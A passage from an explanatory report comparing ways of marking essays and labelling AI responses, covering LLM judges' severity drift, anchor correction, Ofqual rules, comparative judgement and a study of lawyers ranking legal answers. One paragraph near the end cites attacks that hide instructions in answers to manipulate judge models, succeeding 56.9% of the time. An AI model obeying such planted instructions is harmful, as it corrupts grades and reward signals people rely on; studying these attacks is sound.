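| Change of judge | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its scores would fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Human examiners don't drift like this, overnight and across all the marking at once. The provider also withdrew Sonnet 4 from the account during the study, so it never scored the English essays.

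Agreement with human scores changed detectably in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. Developers who monitor agreement would therefore often notice a change, but they still wouldn't know whether the new version was harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

A more direct check is to score the same 20 essays with the old and new versions and compare the two scores for each essay. Differences in quality between the essays then don't affect the comparison, so a small sample is enough. In simulations, this check detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. A developer should save the old version's scores in advance, in case the provider withdraws that version.

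This monitor can detect a change but can't show which version is closer to human standards. To find that out, the developer needs anchor essays that people have marked. Without correction, the judges' typical error on ENEM was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average error on 10 anchor essays reduced it to 167 points. Using 30 anchors reduced it to 162, and using 100 reduced it to 160. More anchors wouldn't help much, because the remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, as with the erratic examiner.

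The errors that remain after correction still affect many pass-or-fail decisions. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges. Before correction, 56% of all essays passed on their human score but failed on the judge's. Correction with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed on the judge's score and failed on the human one, so about a quarter of the decisions still disagreed with the human scores.

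Averaging several scores per essay helps little, because the judges' random variation was already small. Nine of the judges had a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single score, and the other three reached it with two. If Sonnet 4.6 had the average judge's random variation, its typical error would be about 246 points with one score per essay, 243 with three and 242 with an unlimited number. Removing its average severity would reduce the error to about 153. A developer with money for more scoring should therefore spend it on human-marked anchors first.

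Changing the procedure worked better against halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored each of the five ENEM qualities in a separate call instead of all at once, the typical correlation left over between the qualities fell from 0.31 to 0.16. It is unclear whether judge models have more halo than people. They seemed to when Sunkavalli compared judges and human markers on different essays, but not when both had scored the same essays.

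GRPO compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. A judge's constant severity therefore matters less than in an exam, because taking the same number of points off every response doesn't change its distance from the average. Severity still matters if different judges score responses in the same group, if the developer keeps only responses above a fixed score, or if the judge is harsher on good responses than on poor ones. Switching to a new version of the judge during training could also make the model appear to improve or deteriorate suddenly.

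### Where models and people judge differently

Severity can also depend on what a marker is asked about. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already answered the same questions about a collection of 50,070 comments. The researchers used the human answers to fix values for how hateful each comment was and how demanding each question was. They then estimated the models' severity on the same scale, which allowed a direct comparison with the human raters.

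All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. Among a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less. The models were especially ready to apply the overall label "hate speech", but mostly less ready than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. A developer who corrected only for average severity would therefore make the models too reluctant to answer yes to the most serious questions. All nine also had a lower threshold for flagging comments about Muslims than for flagging comments in general.

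Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the answers of four of the models, lowering the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. This shows that a judge's severity can depend on details of the prompt unrelated to the material, although the order of questions is different from the order of two responses.

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted a second scale to the models' answers alone. Before comparing it with the human scale, they shifted one of the two so that the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The separate models for OpenAI's summaries had no such link.

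Even after correction for severity, models and people may have difficulty with different material. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to ratings by 17 judge models. They called a rating task hard if the scores were far from what the Rasch model predicted. Between the three expert raters and the seven largest judge models, estimates of quality correlated at 0.69, but estimates of task difficulty correlated at only 0.09. The full panel of judge models had more trouble than people in rating whether a summary was faithful to its source, and less in rating whether it was coherent.

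This limits a common way to save money, which is to have several judge models score everything and have people review only the cases where the models' scores differ. People will often find those cases easy, which makes their review worthwhile, but the models' scores may match on many cases that people would find difficult or contentious.

### Exam regulators and AI marking

In England, an exam board may not let AI alone decide a candidate's mark. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper from January, restates this rule. The rule follows from the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' guidance for the colleges that teach its courses, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The day before the paper came out, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told a committee of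 MPs that AI was not yet ready to mark GCSEs and A levels, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. AI marking may be biased against some groups of candidates, and its accuracy varies between subjects. Candidates have a right to challenge a mark, which means little if nobody can reliably explain how the AI arrived at it. Ofqual also argues that language models lack true understanding, but the ENEM results justify caution without that argument, since a judge that puts a quarter of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark is unfit to decide grades.

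Ofqual is more positive about using AI to train examiners and to check their work. Mistakes do less harm in these uses. If a judge model wrongly flags an answer because its own mark, corrected for severity, is far from the examiner's, the only result is a second reading. The model could also check every answer, not just the seeds.

*Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from the vocational awarding body NCFE, already allows teachers to use AI when marking coursework, as long as they read all the work in full and check the AI's output for factual errors, bias and proper use of the criteria. This keeps a person responsible for the mark, but the teacher's judgment may not be independent. Experienced examiners stayed much closer to an earlier mark when they could see it, and a teacher who reads the AI's mark first may do the same. Teachers could avoid this by deciding on a mark before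 looking at the AI's.

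## Comparing pieces of work instead of scoring them

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two scripts, says which is better and moves on to another pair. Judges give no marks, so there is no need to correct for differences in their severity.

### From pairs to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they judge each on its own. He also worked out how to turn many comparisons into a scale. Researchers began using the method in the 1990s to compare standards between exams, according to Holmes, Black and Morin's *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a study for Ofqual. From the early 2000s Alastair Pollitt and colleagues promoted it as an alternative to marking, and in 2012 Pollitt described a version in which software uses the results so far to choose each new pair.

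Thurstone's mathematics used the normal distribution. Exam researchers now usually use the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that also links rewards to preferences. If judges prefer script A to script B three times out of four, A is about 1.1 points higher on the scale. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, A is about 2.2 points above C, and the model predicts that judges would prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

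A real exercise has dozens of scripts and a team of judges, and each script appears in many pairs. Software assigns each script a value, fitting the values together so that they make all the judges' choices as probable as possible. It can also flag a judge whose choices often contradict the fitted values, or a script that judges keep disagreeing about.

The usual reliability statistic is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in the fitted values that reflects real differences between scripts:

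$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{variance of the fitted values} - \text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the fitted values}}$$

Reliability depends heavily on the number of comparisons per script. A comparison is most informative when the two scripts are evenly matched, and even then the squared error after $n$ comparisons per script is at least $4/n$. If the scripts' true values have a variance of 1, reliability is therefore at most about $n/(n+4)$, which is 0.71 for 10 comparisons and 0.90 for 36. Pooled results from 49 real exercises are similar. Scripts needed 10 to 14 comparisons each to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90.

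### Many comparisons or one

In preference data, a response may appear in only one comparison. By the same formula, the reliability of its score would be at most 0.20, too low to be useful in an exam.

Reward models work anyway because training estimates the settings of a network that calculates a reward from the text. If responses with wrong dates lose in hundreds of unrelated pairs, the network can learn to give a low reward to a wrong date in a response that nobody has judged. The formula used for exams can't do this, because it estimates a separate value for each script using only which scripts it beat and which it lost to.

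The disadvantage is that a reward model can learn shortcuts, such as rewarding length, and one comparison of a long, poor response is too little evidence to reveal the mistake. An exam script that judges have compared with others 20 times gets its value only from those 20 judgments, so the value can be biased only if the judges were.

Exam researchers make sure that a chain of comparisons links every script to every other, so that all the values are on one scale. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain links responses to different prompts, such as an explanation of the tides and an email about a boiler. The labels can't show which of those two is better, although the reward model will score both.

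### When reported reliability is too high

Pollitt's adaptive method pairs scripts that seem close in quality, because comparing an excellent script with a terrible one tells us little about either. Studies reported very high reliability from fewer comparisons than random pairing would need.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, tested this by simulation and got SSR values above 0.8 from random data. This probably happens because adaptive pairing preserves gaps created by early luck. If judges tossed a coin for every pair, some scripts would win their first few comparisons, and the software would then pair them mostly with other early winners. They would rarely be compared with the early losers again, so few later results would contradict the gap between the two groups. The fitted values would spread out, and the SSR formula would count that spread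 as real differences in quality.

The same thing seems to happen with real judges. In one experiment with 150 GCSE English essays, adaptive pairing gave an SSR of 0.97 with about 14 comparisons per essay, and random pairing gave 0.72 with about 13. Judges also compared every possible pair from a subset of the essays, which allowed the researchers to estimate the inflation. Correcting for it lowered the adaptive figure to 0.84. The adaptive scale also predicted the candidates' other English results slightly less well than the random one did.

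SSR can also be too high when judges hold different standards, according to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*. Preference data often has this problem, since annotators may disagree about whether short or detailed answers are better. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, lists a second widely used measure, split-halves reliability. Researchers divide the data in two, fit a scale to each half and correlate the results. If the two halves come from different judges, the correlation shows whether another group would produce the same order.

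AI developers face a similar risk if they use a reward model to choose which pairs annotators see next. Choosing pairs adaptively may still make good use of annotators' time, but developers should estimate reliability from a separate random sample of pairs.

### Whether comparing beats marking

Holmes and colleagues tested comparative judgement on three history questions from AS exams, which students usually take a year before A levels. The questions were worth 12, 20 and 25 marks, and all asked candidates to analyse historical sources. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners put 60 answers in order in two ways:

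- Each examiner ranked all 60 answers, using six or seven "anchor" answers of known quality as reference points.
- Each examiner also made 60 comparisons between random pairs on screen.

The principal examiners had drawn up a diagram of the qualities of a good historical answer, and the examiners used it instead of a mark scheme. Six to eight examiners had already marked the same answers in the ordinary way in a separate study.

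Individual examiners' rankings correlated with the principal examiner's at 0.59 on average, against 0.57 for ordinary marking, which is no real difference. The paired comparisons had an SSR of about 0.88, but this isn't comparable with the 0.57 because it describes a scale built from the whole team's judgments, not the work of single examiners. To compare all three methods, the researchers checked how well each method's combined order predicted candidates' results on their other history paper. The average correlation was between 0.56 and 0.58 for every method.

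Comparing might still save time. On the 12-mark question, about 130 comparisons, or roughly four per answer, predicted results on the other paper as well as one examiner's marks did. That took about 10½ minutes per answer, against about 15 for ranking. Matching two examiners took about 12½ minutes instead of 30. However, the researchers didn't time the marking and assumed it took about as long as ranking. The fitted scale also became unstable below about 150 comparisons, so an exam board would need a safety margin.

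Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, asked why comparative judgement works. They used the 150 English essays from the adaptive pairing experiment, which 17 examiners had also marked in the study of mark scheme layout described earlier. For each pair of essays that judges had compared, they took one examiner's marks for both essays and counted the one with the higher mark as the winner. If the marks were equal, they picked the winner at random.

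These artificial comparisons predicted candidates' other English results about as well as real comparisons did. The advantage over single marking therefore seems to come from combining many people's judgments in a statistical model, not from the act of comparing. Statistically adjusting each examiner's marks for severity and spread alone removed almost half of random pairing's advantage over single marking, and all of adaptive pairing's.

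Comparative judgement also took longer than double marking. Each comparison took 3.5 minutes, and each essay needed about 13 comparisons. Since every comparison covered two essays, that makes about 23 minutes per essay. Double marking took about 14 minutes per essay, a rough estimate from a questionnaire, and predicted the other results about as well. Some judges may not save any effort by comparing. Research Matters' *Editorial* (2022) notes that some could only choose between two scripts by marking both, even after being told not to.

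### A faster kind of multiple marking

If the number of judgments matters more than their form, an exam board should look for the quickest useful judgment. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested three candidates on GCSE English essays, using 15 experienced markers and a separate set of 150 essays for each method:

- In paired comparison, markers chose the better of two essays.
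- In rank ordering, they put packs of ten essays in order.
- In levels-only marking, ten of the markers gave each essay a level for content and organisation (0 to 6) and another for technical accuracy (0 to 4), without choosing a mark within the level.

To judge the results, Walland and Benton correlated them with candidates' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
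|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Rank ordering | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Paired comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Paired comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Three markers who assigned only a level to each essay took about as long together as one ordinary marker, and they predicted results on the other essay significantly better. Paired comparison needed ten judgments per essay and almost twice as much time to predict those results as well as the three markers did. One marker assigning only levels nearly matched the ordinary marks for the same essays (0.62 against 0.63) in about a third of the time, so choosing an exact mark within a level apparently added little.

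Differences between the three new methods were not statistically significant, partly because each used different essays. Their reliability figures are on different scales, so the correlations are a better guide. The times for the new methods exclude training and come from an experiment without the pressure of live marking. Still, the result fits Benton and Gallacher's explanation, and it suggests that AI projects that want several labels per response could ask three annotators for quick, coarse ratings instead of asking one for a detailed score.

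### Lawyers who compared and lawyers who scored

The strongest evidence for comparing AI responses comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues' *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026). They took 30 tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or finding the clauses in a contract that a takeover would trigger. They recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience, 11 from two law firms and the rest through the data company Snorkel AI.

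For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers at each of three levels, telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance. Each lawyer working on a task saw one answer from each level. Lawyers alternated between two methods. On one task they compared all three pairs of answers, and on the next they scored each answer with Harvey's rubric for that task.

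| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Pairs put in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

(If a rubric gave both answers in a pair the same score, the pair counted as half right.)

The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for one lawyer's judgment. The researchers calculated them for each task after combining all the lawyers' verdicts, about 17 for each pair of levels. If each verdict is right 66.9% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. Combining verdicts therefore turns a gap of 13 percentage points between single judgments into the difference between a nearly perfect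 order and a poor one.

Combining verdicts is useful for ranking AI systems, but most reward data has only one or a few verdicts per pair, so the 66.9% figure is more relevant there. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, but they were usually comparing different answers.

All eight judge models that the researchers tested also did better when comparing than when scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 put 89.0% of pairs in the intended order by comparing and 46.5% by scoring. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%.

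### How much of the advantage was length

These results depend on whether the intended order was the true order of quality, and the prompts that created that order also changed the length of the answers. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers or any of the judge models did.

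Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, after the model had rewritten the weaker answer in each pair to be longer. The excellent answers were unchanged, but they won 43.7% of comparisons, down from 70.3%.

To divide the original advantage, they assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else, then

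$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

which gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. About two thirds of the advantage over guessing therefore went with length, and excellent answers would win about 57% of comparisons if length were balanced. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94% for length's share.

That weakens the claim that comparing captures a lawyer's feel for quality, but it doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have been better as well as longer. We also don't know how much of the lead over rubrics would remain, because nobody scored the rewritten answers with a rubric.

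Another reason for doubt is that lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less. The first group had only seven lawyers and the second had three, so chance may explain the difference. Alternatively, the senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length.

The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to detecting how the answers differed. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on each criterion, about three quarters of the scores were identical. Most criteria in a sample of five rubrics checked for completeness, so they could reveal little about nuance or judgment. Harvey's experts had written the rubrics before this experiment, and Nagl objects that nobody had validated them against graded answers. He adds that rubrics are designed to detect differences in which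 issues answers cover. Real answers differ in this way, he says, but the answers in this experiment differed in every quality at once.

Yang and colleagues partly tested that last objection with 1,500 new pairs in which the six qualities varied separately. GPT-5.4 still did better by comparing than by scoring, 58% to 45%, but no lawyers judged these pairs. The study is good evidence that those rubrics missed differences people noticed, and weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

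### Reasons and fixed standards

Even a perfect ranking would not show why one script placed above another. Nagl favors rubrics because he thinks a grade should apply a stated standard and come with reasons that a candidate can challenge. German law, his main example, requires examiners to give the essential reasons for a grade. With a rubric, a candidate can point to a criterion and the sentence that meets it, but a list of wins and losses offers nothing similar to dispute. It also gives no feedback, and a script's rank may change if stronger or weaker candidates enter. Nagl concludes that pairwise comparison suits leaderboards better than exams.

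Holmes and colleagues are less worried about appeals. They argue that a rank based on many judges' decisions is highly defensible, and that reviews should be unnecessary because no single examiner decided the mark. This is a good answer to a candidate who fears a careless or unusually harsh examiner, but not to one whose short, excellent essay lost because most judges prefer long ones. The legal experiment suggests that such cases are possible.

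Nagl's objections apply less when judges compare answers using a rubric and give a reason for each choice. On four sets of US law school finals that Nagl reviews, a judge model that compared answers using the professor's rubric did about as well as one that scored them. Comparing each script with fixed anchor answers, as in the history study, would also stop its position from depending on who else took the exam. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested anchored comparisons of legal answers in which judges give a reason for each criterion.

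Rewards also have to be hard to manipulate. Nagl cites one study in which attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time against judge models with rubrics, and another in which phrases designed to win high marks worked less well on pairwise judges than on scoring judges. But pairwise judges still have the length and position biases described earlier.

### Choosing a method for reward data

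Comparisons suit qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Annotators can probably agree on which of two explanations of the tides a ten-year-old would find clearer, even if they can't write a criterion for clarity. Comparisons also help when both responses would pass every item on a checklist. Developers should balance length between the better and worse responses where they can, or at least measure how often annotators prefer the longer one.

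Rubrics suit requirements that a response either meets or doesn't, such as keeping the correct date in the email to the landlord. They also work better than comparisons when both responses might be unacceptable. If someone asks for medical advice and both responses recommend a dangerous dose, a rubric can fail both, but a comparison still produces a winner, and the label doesn't record that neither response should be rewarded.

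Whether comparing or scoring takes less work depends on who judges and how often. The times in the legal experiment exclude writing the rubrics. For a Chinese legal benchmark that Nagl describes, experts spent about three hours building each item, including its rubric. A project that needs one verdict on each of thousands of prompts may need less work if it uses comparisons. But once a rubric exists, a judge model can apply it to every response that training produces. Comparing every pair among 16 responses to one prompt takes 120 comparisons, whereas scoring them takes 16 judgments. Comparing each response with one fixed anchor also takes 16, though a good result then depends on choosing the anchor well.

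Many tasks need both rubrics and comparisons. A developer could first use a rubric to reject responses with factual errors, then ask annotators to compare the rest for tone and clarity. This prevents a well-written response with a wrong date from winning, and annotators don't have to give tone and clarity a numerical score.

None of these studies shows which method trains a better model. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models, but they didn't run a training experiment. They suggest using the lawyers' data to fit one reward model to the comparisons and another to the rubric scores, then testing both on new tasks. For that test to be informative, the new tasks would need good short answers as well as good long ones.
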